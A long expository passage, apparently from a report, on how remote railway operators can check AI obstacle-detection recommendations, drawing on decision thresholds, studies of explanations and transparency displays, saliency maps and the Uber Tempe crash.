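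Evidence from another source is safer to rely on than a second reading of the same image. It might come from a camera at the crossing, the signaller, the driver of a train on the next track, or a passenger on the intercom. Each source still needs checking for shared weaknesses, since fog that obscures the original image can also obscure the crossing camera's view.

### When the evidence is good enough to go

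No evidence removes all doubt, so the operator needs to know roughly how much is acceptable. Let *p* be the probability, after all checks, that an obstacle is there and the train should stay stopped. Let *C* be the loss from a collision and *D* the loss from the delay if the train stays stopped when the track is clear. Assume that right decisions cause no loss.

Going costs *pC* on average, because the collision happens only if the obstacle is real. Staying costs (1 − *p*)*D* on average, because the delay is wasted only if the track is clear. Going is the better choice when

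*pC* < (1 − *p*)*D*,

which rearranges to the release rule:

***p* < *D*/(*D* + *C*).**

If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as the delay, releasing the train is justified only when the probability of an obstacle is below 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. An operator who is 99.9% sure that the track is clear is not sure enough, because the remaining 0.1% is about ten times that limit.

Operators are not expected to calculate this during a shift. Any practice of releasing trains implies some ratio between the harm of a death and the harm of a delay, though many people will object to putting the two on the same scale. A railway can choose that ratio in advance instead of leaving it to one tired operator at night. The rule also shows which circumstances can legitimately change the answer. Moving at walking pace lowers *C* because a collision would do less harm. A long wait in an unheated train raises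 *D*, so the same evidence may justify a release after an hour but not after a minute.

### Two checks on a thousand requests

These invented numbers show how the rule works with a system and an operator. Of 1,000 requests, 20 involve a real obstacle. The system recommends "go" for 10% of these and for 95% of the clear tracks. The operator misses 5% of obstacles and passes 97% of clear tracks.

| Requests still leading to "go" | Real obstacle | Clear track | *p* |
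|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 20 | 980 | 0.02 |
| System recommends "go" | 2 | 931 | 0.0021 |
| Operator agrees, errors independent | 0.1 | 903 | 0.00011 |
| Operator agrees, operator's misses all fall on the system's | 1 | 903 | 0.0011 |

If the errors are independent, the operator misses 5% of the two obstacles that the system missed, or 0.1. Each "go" multiplies the odds of an obstacle by the chance of a "go" on a blocked track divided by the chance of a "go" on a clear one. The odds start at 20 to 980. The system's "go" multiplies them by 0.10/0.95 and the operator's by 0.05/0.97, so the final odds are about 9,000 to 1 against an obstacle.

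Suppose instead that the operator misses only obstacles that the system also misses. The operator's overall miss rate is still 5%, or one of the 20 obstacles, but that obstacle is one of the two the system missed. The operator therefore misses 50% of the obstacles for which the check matters.

With *C* at 10,000 times *D*, the limit is about 0.0001 and both versions of the check fail. The independent check fails narrowly, and would pass if the operator missed 4.5% of obstacles instead of 5%. The check with shared misses exceeds the limit by a factor of eleven. At walking pace, with *C* at 1,000 times *D*, the limit rises to about 0.001. The independent check then passes easily, but the check with shared misses still fails narrowly.

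In the shared case, the system's recommendation does not make a release any safer. An operator who judged all 1,000 requests without it would let one obstacle through in about 950 releases, so *p* would again be about 0.001.

A third source can make some releases possible. Suppose the operator telephones someone at the crossing who overlooks a real obstacle one time in five, independently of the earlier checks, and never reports one that is absent. In the independent case, an "all clear" reduces *p* from 0.00011 to 0.00002, which is low enough to go at normal speed. In the shared case, it reduces *p* only to 0.0002, twice the limit. The call therefore can't change the decision about normal speed in the shared case, though an "all clear" would be enough for a release at walking pace.

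### How errors come to be shared

Some obstacles are harder for both the operator and the software, so their misses may not be independent, however different the two seem. Suppose that half of the obstacles in the invented example are easy and neither side ever misses them, while the system misses 20% of the hard half and the operator misses 10%. The averages are still 10% and 5%, but both now miss the same obstacle in 1% of cases instead of 0.5%. This doubles *p* to 0.00022, even though neither has influenced the other. Dark objects at night probably belong in the hard half, since drivers detect them late in field tests. Shared misses become more common still if the system influences the operator, because an operator who reads "track clear" before looking at the picture may overlook an obstacle.

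Gleirscher and colleagues' calculation for freight trains shows how much the rate of dangerous misses can depend on whether detection modules fail independently. If each of a module's two channels independently misses 4% of obstacles, the module misses 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%. With three such modules and an assumed two obstacles or episodes of degraded images per day, a dangerous miss would occur about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour, far below the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷. But if all three modules missed the same obstacles, the rate would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, more than a thousand times too high. Better channels alone would not bring that down to the tolerable rate, since according to Gleirscher and colleagues the published results in 2023 gave no reason to expect a miss rate below 2% from either kind of channel.

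Gleirscher and colleagues consider bad weather the only unavoidable common cause of failure across the channels. They expect at least one channel to detect that its images show only fog or noise, so that the train stops. For the other common causes, they propose a statistical test that identifies the pixels on which each channel based its answer and checks whether the two sets are related. If they are, the developers retrain the neural network or change its structure. They report no results from this test, and passing it would not show that the channels fail independently, because two programs can use different pixels and still both miss a dark object.

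A railway could test human operators more directly by showing them recorded scenes in which the system wrongly recommended "go", mixed with ordinary ones, and counting how many of the wrong recommendations they accept. The calculation of *p* should use that figure rather than an operator's average performance over all scenes.

### Why wrong recommendations are so rare

In the invented example, the system recommends "go" 933 times and is wrong twice, so an operator who approved every "go" without looking would be right 99.8% of the time. An operator who answers 20 requests per shift meets a wrong "go" about once in 25 shifts. Between those errors, careful checking has no visible benefit, and it delays 28 trains on clear track for every thousand requests.

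Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for measuring whether operators validate recommendations. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Justified or Just Convincing?* when they tested whether the reasons given by language models help people recognise wrong answers. They give equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, and within each group to cases that raters judged rightly and wrongly without seeing the reasons. Someone who accepts everything scores only 0.5, the same as guessing. A control centre could likewise report its operators' performance on wrong recommendations separately.

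The proportion of real obstacles also changes with the circumstances. If the invented system and operator met 2 obstacles in 1,000 requests instead of 20, *p* after two independent "go" judgements would be about 0.00001, and the train could leave at normal speed. After a storm, they might meet 200. Then *p* would be about 0.0014, too high even for walking pace, although the system and operator were just as accurate as before.

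False alarms can far outnumber real obstacles, judging by published figures. The Russian team SakhalIIn is developing lidar detection for driverless metro trains. Its software models an empty tunnel and flags departures from that model, so cable brackets, drainage channels or a cloud of dust can trigger false alarms. In Profile.ru, the developers claim to have reduced false emergency stops on sections of a new metro line from 10.3 to 1.8 per kilometre. Even after that large improvement, a train would make 36 false stops on a 20-kilometre trip.

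Suppose, for illustration, that such a train meets a real obstacle once in 10,000 kilometres and detects it. It would make 18,000 false stops for each real one, so the probability of an obstacle at any given stop would be about 0.00006, already below the limit of 0.0001. The release rule would then favour going over staying even if the operator had not looked at all. Enough false alarms therefore make blind approval look reasonable, but it would also release the train towards the one real obstacle. The operator has a third option, which is to look before deciding. This is still worthwhile because, with *C* at 10,000 times *D*, releasing without a look carries an expected loss of 0.56 *D*, far more than the loss from spending a few seconds on a useful picture.

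The developers also state that the system detects a real person on the track at 55.5 metres in practically 100% of cases, but the figure comes from 58 of 60 frames, or 96.7%. Even if the frames were independent tests, that result would be compatible with a miss rate anywhere from about 1% to 11%. Frames from one recording are much less informative than independent tests, because they may show the same person in the same place. However, software that combines several frames can miss a person in two of them and still brake. At the braking rate used earlier, 55.5 metres is enough to stop only from about 34 km/h or less.

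### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that a system's explanations, which many developers hope will make it easier to validate, improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. They set a demanding standard for improvement, "complementary performance", in which the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

Fok and Weld illustrate the idea with a maze. The software reports whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and the person must decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person has to solve the maze or trust the software blindly. If the software highlights a path, the person can trace it and confirm the answer in seconds. Fok and Weld compare this with a class of mathematical problems whose solutions may be very hard to find but are quick to check. They argue that a partial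 explanation, such as a highlighted path covering 90% of the route, would probably still save enough work to be useful.

A valid path through the maze proves that the exit can be reached, but a highlighted path that runs through a wall does not prove that no other path exists. Stop-or-go recommendations have the same asymmetry, and "stay", the easier one to verify, is also the less dangerous one to get wrong. The system can support "stay" by pointing to the van. To support "go", it has to show that the train's whole path is clear, which no single highlighted object can do. The nearest equivalent would be a recording of the van driving away, together with a current view of the whole path that marks every part the cameras cannot see.

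In Fok and Weld's variation on the maze, the software has to choose the nearest of three exits. They predict that showing only the path to the chosen exit will not help much, because the person still has to work out the other two, but that showing all three paths will. An operator comparing "go" with "stay" likewise needs the evidence for both.

Most explanations fail to expose two kinds of mistake. The system may be wrong for a plausible reason, such as recommending "go" because it correctly recognises the sheeting but misses the person asleep beneath it. It may also be right for the wrong reason. If it recommends "stay" because of a shadow while a person is standing outside the highlighted area, an operator who correctly dismisses the shadow may send the train into the person.

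Fok and Weld support their thesis with 29 results from published experiments on tasks such as predicting reoffending, spotting fake reviews and classifying images. In 21 of them, the explanation did not allow verification, and the human-AI team did not outperform both the person and the AI working alone. In five, the explanation allowed verification and the team outperformed both. The team also outperformed both in the remaining three, but it had done so when people saw only the recommendation and a confidence score, so the explanation may have contributed nothing.

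The pattern may look neater than it is, because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results had been published. The boundary is not always obvious. They classify a written rationale for multiple-choice questions about long documents as unverifiable, but an interactive one for a similar task as verifiable. None of the experiments involved releasing a vehicle. However, the broader disappointment with explanations has independent support from a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, cited by Guo, Ustun and Hullman, which found that adding explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

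### Replies to the thesis

One reply is that an explanation can help people who can't verify the answer. Guo, Wu and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with a prediction from software. Nobody can verify a house price from a list of features. The researchers disguised two features so that they meant nothing to participants, but one version of the software could use them. That version's prediction alone reduced people's percentage error by 5.96 points. Adding a standard explanation, which showed how much each feature had affected the prediction, made no difference (5.88 points). When the display also highlighted where the software had information that people lacked, the reduction was 6.94 points.

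This gain of about one point does not refute Fok and Weld, because the experiment measured improvement over people working alone, not whether the team outperformed the software. The researchers also built the difference in information into the task. But the gain does suggest a second use for explanations: telling people when the system has evidence they lack. An operator looking at a blank, foggy picture has reason to stay stopped if the lidar has detected something solid. The same display could mislead operators if they treated every lidar echo as better evidence than their own.

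Better examples can also help people spot a model's mistakes. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), people judged a classifier's answers using similar cases, chosen either by a standard method or by a new one that considers the important features. With the new method, they gave wrong classifications lower ratings for correctness (2.49 against 2.83), rated correct ones about the same, and took less time (12.9 seconds against 15.7). This fits Fok and Weld's view that verifiability comes in degrees. The participants did not find the new method's examples more helpful, so operators' opinions of a display are a poor guide to whether it exposes mistakes.

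Fok and Weld suggest that interactive explanations might make more answers verifiable, but *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024) gives reason for caution. People could direct a bird classifier's attention to parts of a photograph and see its answer change. In one case, the classifier correctly identified a rufous hummingbird but changed its answer to Anna's hummingbird after a person redirected it, which made people more likely to reject the original, correct label. Similarly, an operator who can keep asking the software to look again may get it to report a clear track when there is an obstacle.

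More accurate software will not necessarily be easier to check. Zhu and colleagues found that the most accurate language models tended to give the answers that were hardest to verify. Training one model on people's preferences lowered raters' success with the hardest-to-spot wrong answers from 72% to 60%, perhaps because the mistakes became more fluent. In a small test, the models' reasons did not help 19 students, who made 81% of judgements correctly with the reasons and 84% with only the answers. Neither rewording the reasons nor adding well-calibrated expressions of confidence helped raters find errors. Comparing an answer with other attempts at the same problem helped in mathematics, and outside fact-checking helped with questions of fact.

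These were text problems, so the numbers do not transfer to obstacle detection. But both successful methods gave the reader information missing from the original answer. A new picture or a call to the crossing does the same for an operator.

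## What the system can disclose about its decision

A new picture or a call to the crossing gives the operator information from outside the system. The system also has information that a live picture does not show, such as how it classified the object a few seconds ago, which sensors it used, and what it will do if the object moves. Designers have to decide how much of this to put on the operator's screen.

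The literature uses three overlapping terms for such disclosure. Observability means that the operator can see the system's state, for example whether the lidar is working. Transparency is broader. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines it as the quality of an interface that lets an operator comprehend an intelligent agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. An explanation is narrower, because it gives the reason for one output.

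A screen message such as "Lidar off since 21:40" makes the system's state observable but doesn't explain its decision. "Classified as plastic because the surface shines" explains the decision but doesn't tell the operator that the lidar is off. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, stress that even a fully transparent system is not necessarily explainable, since users have to take in and accept the explanation. For example, a printout of every number in a neural network would be fully transparent, but control room operators couldn't use it.

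### Seeing through and seeing into

Engineers also use "transparent" in two opposite senses. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a study for the US nuclear industry, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) call these seeing-through, where the user does not notice the automation, and seeing-into, where the user can see how it works. They suggest the word "apparency" for the second sense to avoid confusion.

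Seeing-through automation can work very well. Electronic stability control silently corrects a car's loss of grip, and Skraaning and colleagues see little reason to show drivers how it works. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a failure of the same approach. Boeing had added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated too steep a climb. The designers assumed pilots would never need to intervene, and the flight crew manual did not mention the software. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor triggered it, and the pilots fought an automatic function they had no means of understanding.

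A remote operator needs two kinds of transparency. The video link should be good enough for the operator to concentrate on the crossing instead of the equipment, which is the ideal in remote control. The operator should also be able to inspect the recommendation. These aims can conflict, because an operator who no longer notices the link may also fail to notice that the picture is frozen or outdated. The screen should therefore show the age of the image even when everything appears to be working.

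### What the Tempe test car did not disclose

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated driving system was in control, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the impact speed as 39 mph, or about 17 metres per second.

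The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 100 metres away. It tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. Streetsblog's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) reports that the system kept switching its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. The software had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

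IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that the software assumed an unknown object was stationary. Each time the label changed, it treated Herzberg as a new object and lost the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to calculate that a collision was likely. In terms of the five claims, the software was right about presence for more than five seconds, but it repeatedly lost its evidence about path because it was uncertain about kind, even though a solid object was moving towards the car's lane whichever label was correct.

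At 1.2 seconds before impact (1.3 in the NTSB's preliminary findings), the software determined that the car could neither stop nor steer clear in time. Braking could still have reduced the force of the collision, but a feature called "action suppression", which Uber's engineers had added to prevent unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, delayed the response. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, with the car about 3.5 metres from Herzberg. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked only afterwards.

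Until that alarm, the system did not alert the operator that it was tracking something, that its classification was unstable, or that it had found a collision unavoidable. KQED, citing the preliminary findings, reported that the system relied on an attentive operator to intervene but was not designed to alert her.

An earlier warning could have left enough time to stop. Four seconds before impact, a car travelling at 39 mph is about 70 metres away. If the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car stops in about 48 metres. The warning would have had to be audible, because the operator was looking down towards her phone and would probably have missed a label flickering on a screen. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety management among the contributing factors.

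Better software was a more direct remedy than sounding an alarm at every change of label. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised system would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The alarms might also have sounded needlessly, since harmless objects may change labels often. A remote operator deciding about a stopped train has an easier task than the Tempe operator and can read a short history, such as "Now classified as sheeting, earlier as a person", which is much more useful than the final label alone.

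### Three levels of disclosure

Chen and colleagues, working mainly at the US Army Research Laboratory, organised such information in the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. It borrows from engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next. Endsley's levels describe what the person knows, whereas the SAT levels describe what the interface should disclose about the automated agent:

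- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed action. For obstacle detection, this includes what the system perceives.
- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind the proposal, including the constraints the agent took into account.
- Level 3 covers what the agent expects to follow, the likelihood of success, and any uncertainty about the projection.

The levels need not build on each other. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected result, levels 1 and 3. Level 2 becomes important when the proposal looks wrong. Chen and colleagues describe a display for choosing among several unmanned vehicles, in which the software recommends one that is not the closest to the target. The opacity of each vehicle's icon shows how well that vehicle suits the task, so the operator can see that the closest one lacks the right equipment. Without that information,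 the operator might override a correct recommendation.

For the train that has stopped in front of plastic sheeting, invented messages at the three levels could read as follows.

| Level | Message to the operator | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Stopped. Flat object about two metres long across the left rail, 20 metres ahead. Class: plastic sheeting. Image two seconds old. Proposal: continue at 5 km/h." | Presence, path and, to some extent, kind, by comparing the message with the picture |
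| 2 | "Class based on shine and a moving edge. Earlier class: person, for four seconds. The middle is 30 centimetres high and has not moved. Rule applied: a train may pass over loose plastic at 5 km/h. No camera view under the object or beside the coaches." | Kind, by looking for other causes of the raised middle. Harm, by asking whether the rule fits this object |
| 3 | "Loose sheeting should shift in the next gust. At 5 km/h the train will reach it in 14 seconds and press it flat. If the front camera detects a person first, the train will brake and stop within three metres." | Kind, by watching the next gust. Harm and part of the action, by judging whether the expected result is plausible and what happens if it is wrong |

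The level 1 message allows a quick comparison but gives little reason to doubt the word "sheeting". The level 2 message gives two reasons to doubt it, the earlier classification as a person and the raised middle. It also shows that the recommendation depends on a rule about loose plastic, which would not apply if somebody were lying underneath.

The first sentence of the level 3 message helps with validation because it contains a prediction the operator can test before releasing the train. If the wind picks up and the edge flaps while the middle stays still, something is probably holding the middle down. The prediction that the train will press the sheeting flat is far less useful, because the operator would discover a mistake only when the train hit the object.

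None of the messages reveals the passenger beside the third coach. The operator learns from the level 2 message that the cameras do not cover that area, and so knows to ask the train crew, if there is one, or find another view. The operator can therefore only partly check the claim about action from the system's own information.

In Chen and colleagues' design for a robot that accompanies foot soldiers, the robot also discloses missing information at level 2. If it plans to cross an area but has no data on where it could find cover from enemy fire, it notifies the operator. Another designer could reasonably put this missing information at level 1, as part of the system's current state, or at level 3, as a reason for uncertainty about the result. This ambiguity has complicated attempts to test the model.

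### A test with urban rail drivers

An experiment based on Chengdu Metro Line 9 comes closest to testing the SAT levels on a railway. Its 32 participants, aged 20 to 23 and all trained in train driving, used a simulator at GoA2. Each drove for about 30 minutes with each of three displays, in random order. The simplest display gave continuous feedback on the train's state and the required action. The second added reasons, such as that the train ahead was closer than the safe braking distance. The third added predictions as well, including five seconds' notice of a change in driving mode.

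Each drive included a fault in which the display showed instructions to brake and, later, to make an emergency stop. In another event, the system failed to detect an object on the track, so none of the displays showed it. The simulator also paused twice per drive while participants answered questions about the situation.

| Average result | Feedback | Feedback and reasons | Feedback, reasons and predictions |
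|---|---|---|---|
| Braking after the first command | 1.66 s | 1.68 s | 1.10 s |
| Emergency braking after a command | 1.51 s | 1.43 s | 0.77 s |
| Braking for the undetected object | 1.41 s | 1.39 s | 1.52 s |
| Time looking at the display, per drive | 95 s | 105 s | 179 s |
| Workload score | 3.46 | 3.66 | 4.10 |
| Stated confidence in the system, out of 7 | 4.00 | 4.47 | 3.97 |

Predictions made the participants much faster at obeying commands. This does not show that they understood the situation better, because the early notice also gave them time to prepare. With predictions, they were slightly slower on average to brake for the object the system had missed, but this difference could have been due to chance.

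In their answers during the freezes, participants anticipated events better with predictions on the screen than with feedback and reasons alone, but they reported current facts such as speed and signals less accurately than with either simpler display. They looked at the display for about 10% of the drive when it showed predictions, and about 5% when it gave only feedback. In interviews, some said they waited for the next instruction instead of watching the tunnel. An operator at a desk could similarly read the account of the sheeting without studying the picture.

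Adding reasons did not significantly improve braking times or comprehension scores, yet participants trusted this display most, and more of them preferred it than preferred either alternative. A developer who relied on their opinions would choose a display that had not measurably improved driving.

The experiment is a limited guide to validation because participants never had to reject a wrong braking command. The system's commands were correct, and a display that speeds up obedience to a correct command could also speed up obedience to an incorrect one, which this experiment could not have shown. The drivers also met the same kinds of event in all three drives, so they may have come to expect an object on the track.

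### Nuclear control rooms, soldiers and ships

Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the SAT model while considering how much future automation should reveal to nuclear plant operators. Almost all the research they found came from military command and control. Task performance improved in some tests as levels of transparency were added, but did not follow the predicted pattern in others. Most changes in workload were weak or statistically insignificant. Trust rose convincingly in one study, but only in certain blocks of trials in another. Of the two studies that reported situation awareness, one found small improvements and the other found none.

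They concluded that the technical basis for seeing-into transparency was insufficient to guide design. For control rooms, they cite a 2009 experiment in HAMMLAB, a nuclear plant simulator in Norway, as evidence that such transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. Because they give no figures for that effect, designers can treat the experiment as a warning but can't use it to estimate how much information is too much.

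The model's developers read the evidence more favourably. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, their 2018 summary, draws on several of the same experiments and reports that task performance and the perceived trustworthiness of the agent consistently rose with transparency. Part of the disagreement may be about the standard of proof. A display with all three levels can beat one with a single level even if some levels don't help or the model explains the benefit incorrectly. Skraaning and colleagues also wanted comparisons with a baseline that had no added transparency.

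Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of autonomous ships, whose shore-based operators also have to accept or override proposed manoeuvres. They found that explanations improve understanding more consistently than they improve trust. They also cite a criticism that most guidelines on trust and transparency in this field are based on subjective experience instead of tests.

In one experiment from the review, an operator in a ship's bridge simulator used radar either alone or with a camera that had a limited field of view. With the camera, the operator chose a more conservative and safer manoeuvre, slowing down before turning sharply. This change in behaviour is stronger evidence than a questionnaire about trust, but a comparison this small shows only that such an effect is possible.

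### Why the findings conflict

Some of the conflict comes from comparing different displays that share a name. Skraaning and colleagues found that designers placed the same kind of content at different levels, sometimes even within one interface. Many experiments also add each level to the previous one, as in Chengdu, so if performance falls with the fullest display, the cause could be either the new kind of information or the extra reading.

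The measured benefit of a display also depends on how reliable the automation is in the experiment. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. With a plain display, operators accept 80% of recommendations, whether right or wrong, and make 740 correct decisions. A display with persuasive reasons raises acceptance to 95%, and the total rises to 860. Performance appears much better, but operators now accept 95 of the 100 wrong recommendations instead of 80. The same display would lower the total only if fewer than half of the recommendations were right.

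Trust scores cannot resolve this, because whether trust should rise or fall depends on the system. Chen and colleagues state that they do not expect trust to increase with transparency. An operator who learns from a display that a system is unreliable ought to trust it less. The lower confidence that the Chengdu participants reported with predictions is therefore neither a success nor a failure by itself.

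Chen and colleagues instead classify what the operator does with each recommendation. The desired outcomes are accepting a right recommendation and correctly overriding a wrong one, and the familiar errors are over-reliance and under-reliance. The classification also includes a case in which the operator overrides a wrong recommendation with another wrong action. For example, an operator might rightly refuse to let the train pass over the sheeting, then send a crew member to inspect it without first stopping traffic on the neighbouring track. A test that counts every rejected recommendation as a success would miss that mistake.

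## Whether detection overlays and model explanations expose mistakes

A message such as "Class: plastic sheeting" describes the system's decision in words. The system can also mark what it has detected on the camera picture, using bounding boxes or coloured outlines that the operator can compare with the scene. Developers use saliency maps and concept-based explanations to show why the system gave an answer. An operator could use any of these to check a recommendation, but each reveals different mistakes.

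### How each display works

An object detector outputs a list of the objects it finds in an image, each with a class, a score and the coordinates of a rectangle. The display software usually draws only the rectangles whose score exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a person with a score of 0.4 gets no box and looks the same on the screen as a person the detector never found. Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles* that one box may contain several pedestrians, so the operator can't tell whether the system has detected all of them or only one.

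A coloured outline requires a model that assigns every pixel to an object or the background. The display software then colours the pixels of each person or vehicle. This shows the object's shape, so the operator can see whether somebody's arm reaches over the rail. It can also expose a partial mistake, such as colouring an adult but not the child in their arms.

Brandt and colleagues call this colouring "saliency mapping" and describe the coloured pixels as the ones the algorithm used to identify the object. In most of the literature, a saliency map shows which pixels influenced the system's answer. The pixels coloured here are part of the answer itself, and the evidence for it may lie elsewhere in the picture. For example, a model trained on photographs in which people nearly always stand on platforms might learn to use the platform edge as a clue. It could still colour a person perfectly,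 and the operator would see no sign that it had used the edge.

A true saliency map marks the parts of the image that drove an output. One of the most popular methods, Grad-CAM, works on neural networks that convert a picture into a stack of coarse grids. Each grid *A*ₖ has high values wherever the network has found a certain pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score for a class, such as "person", would rise if the values in a grid increased slightly, and averages this over the grid to obtain a weight *w*ₖ. It then adds up the weighted grids at each position (*i*, *j*) and sets negative totals to zero:

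*H*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)).

The software stretches *H* to the size of the picture and displays it as a heatmap. The grids are coarse, so a distant person may fall within a single cell.

Romy Müller, one of the two psychologists who interviewed the train drivers, notes in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (2024) that such maps show where the relevant pixels are but not what the model took them to be. A bright spot on the raised middle of the plastic sheeting could mean that the model correctly recognised a fold or that it mistook a shoulder for one. The same picture can also have several maps, which *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes by the question each one answers. It warns that users may misinterpret a map if they have a different question in mind. An operator wants to know why the system chose "sheeting" rather than "person", but a standard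 map only shows what supported "sheeting".

Concept-based explanations give the operator some indication of what the model responded to in an image. The software searches a collection for other images, or parts of images, that activate the model in a similar way, and shows several of them next to the original. If the raised middle of the sheeting brings up five folded tarpaulins, the classification looks reasonable, but if it brings up people in raincoats, the operator has good reason to refuse the release.

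| Display | Mistake about the sheeting that it could expose | Mistake that it would leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | The box surrounds a puddle next to the sheeting | Someone is lying under the sheeting |
| Coloured outline | The colour for "sheeting" also covers a boot at the edge | Someone is lying completely covered |
| Saliency map | The score for "sheeting" came from the wet stones beside it | The score came from the right place, but the model misread it |
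| Concept-based explanation | The similar images show people in raincoats | The similar images all show sheeting, but only in daylight |

If the model has not detected an object at all, none of these displays marks it, and the operator has to find it in the picture.

### What saliency maps do for people's decisions

Müller reviewed 68 user studies, from 52 publications, on whether saliency maps improve people's performance. Some found that the maps helped, but many found no effect and some found that they made performance worse. The result depended on whether participants judged the AI, for instance by predicting its answer or looking for a bias, or judged the picture with the AI's help. The maps helped less often when participants judged the picture, and then usually only when the AI was right. When participants judged the AI, the maps usually helped only when it was wrong.

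An operator deciding whether the track is clear is judging the picture. On this evidence, a saliency map is most likely to help when the recommendation is already correct. An engineer looking for weaknesses in the detector has more to gain from explanations. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that railway companies already apply explanation methods to software that recognises trackside signals or classifies wheel damage, and that these methods help data scientists and business experts with debugging and validation. *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026) describes an augmented-reality app that people experienced in AI use to look for a detector's weaknesses, such as trouble finding a television remote on a cluttered desk.

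*Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025) illustrates the problem for people who judge images. Participants checked whether software had correctly aligned a flat medical image with a three-dimensional one. They were right 55% of the time unaided, 71% with an AI's verdict, and 68% with the verdict plus an explanation. The researchers weighted these figures to reflect how often the AI is right in practice. The three-point gap may be due to chance. But participants often failed to override the AI when it was wrong, and they still rated the version with explanations higher for trust and helpfulness.

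### Boxes and colouring for remote assistants

Brandt and colleagues tested coloured boxes and colour fills as overlays for the remote assistants of Level 4 road vehicles. They recruited 114 participants, mainly from residents of Braunschweig, LinkedIn users and acquaintances. Each participant watched seven computer-generated videos online, showing the view from a car's front camera and ending in a minimal risk manoeuvre. In one, pedestrians crossed in front of a truck parked beside a construction site. In another, oncoming traffic hid cyclists on a one-way street. One group saw vehicles and pedestrians in coloured boxes, another saw them filled with colour, a third saw both overlays, and a fourth saw the plain video.

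The researchers expected the more transparent displays to improve participants' understanding and situation awareness, and to lower their trust and complacency because they would see the system's limits. Participants rated all four in questionnaires.

| Average rating (scale 1 to 5) | Plain video | Boxes | Colouring | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and predictability | 3.13 | 3.18 | 3.17 | 3.08 |
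| Trust | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.20 | 3.16 |
| Complacency | 2.82 | 2.75 | 3.14 | 3.03 |

The type of display had no significant effect on understanding (p = .408), trust (p = .748) or situation awareness in any of the seven scenarios. Complacency differed across the four groups overall (p = .042), but no two groups differed significantly from each other. The paper reports ten of these overall tests. If the displays had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below .05 about 40% of the time.

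The paper is also inconsistent about complacency, which its discussion describes as lowest with colouring but its results show was highest there. The groups in the results add up to 109 people instead of 114, although the statistical tests are consistent with 114. The paper reports ages from 18 to 47, with a mean of 41.5 and a standard deviation of 14.9, but that range and mean allow a standard deviation of at most about 11.4. These may be reporting errors, but they are another reason not to base a design on a p-value so close to the significance threshold.

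A larger problem is that the detections in the videos were always correct, so the experiment could not test whether boxes or colouring help people find mistakes. Participants also never had to decide whether the car should continue. To test validation, the researchers would have had to leave some of the hidden cyclists unmarked and ask participants whether it was safe to continue.

Brandt and colleagues suggest that their scenes may have been too easy for the marks to be useful. They cite a 2025 experiment by Schrank and colleagues in which visual aids improved remote assistants' situation awareness in fog and rain. Marks may well help people find detected objects in poor visibility, but the detector is also more likely to leave objects unmarked in those conditions.

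### Rating a system that misses people

Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, included detection mistakes. She ran three experiments, each with 33 lay participants. They viewed 48 sequences of ten still images, and each image showed one to 15 people near the tracks. Some sequences showed ordinary station scenes, and others showed people in a shunting yard, for example crossing the tracks or lying on them.

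The AI in these experiments was simulated. Transparent red ellipses, added by hand, marked the people the AI had supposedly detected, so Müller controlled every mistake. Participants saw the original and the marked image side by side. They rated how well the AI had performed from 0 to 100, first for each image and then for the whole sequence, and explained the second rating in writing.

In each experiment, the AI made no mistakes in a third of the sequences and missed a person who was relatively hard to see in another third. The remaining third differed between the experiments.

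| Experiment | No mistakes | Hard-to-see person missed | Remaining third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0 | 66.2 | 53.9 (person in plain view missed) |
| 2 | 95.1 | 65.3 | 78.8 (false alarm) |
| 3 | 95.8 | 71.5 | 65.1 (hard-to-see person missed, plus a false alarm) |

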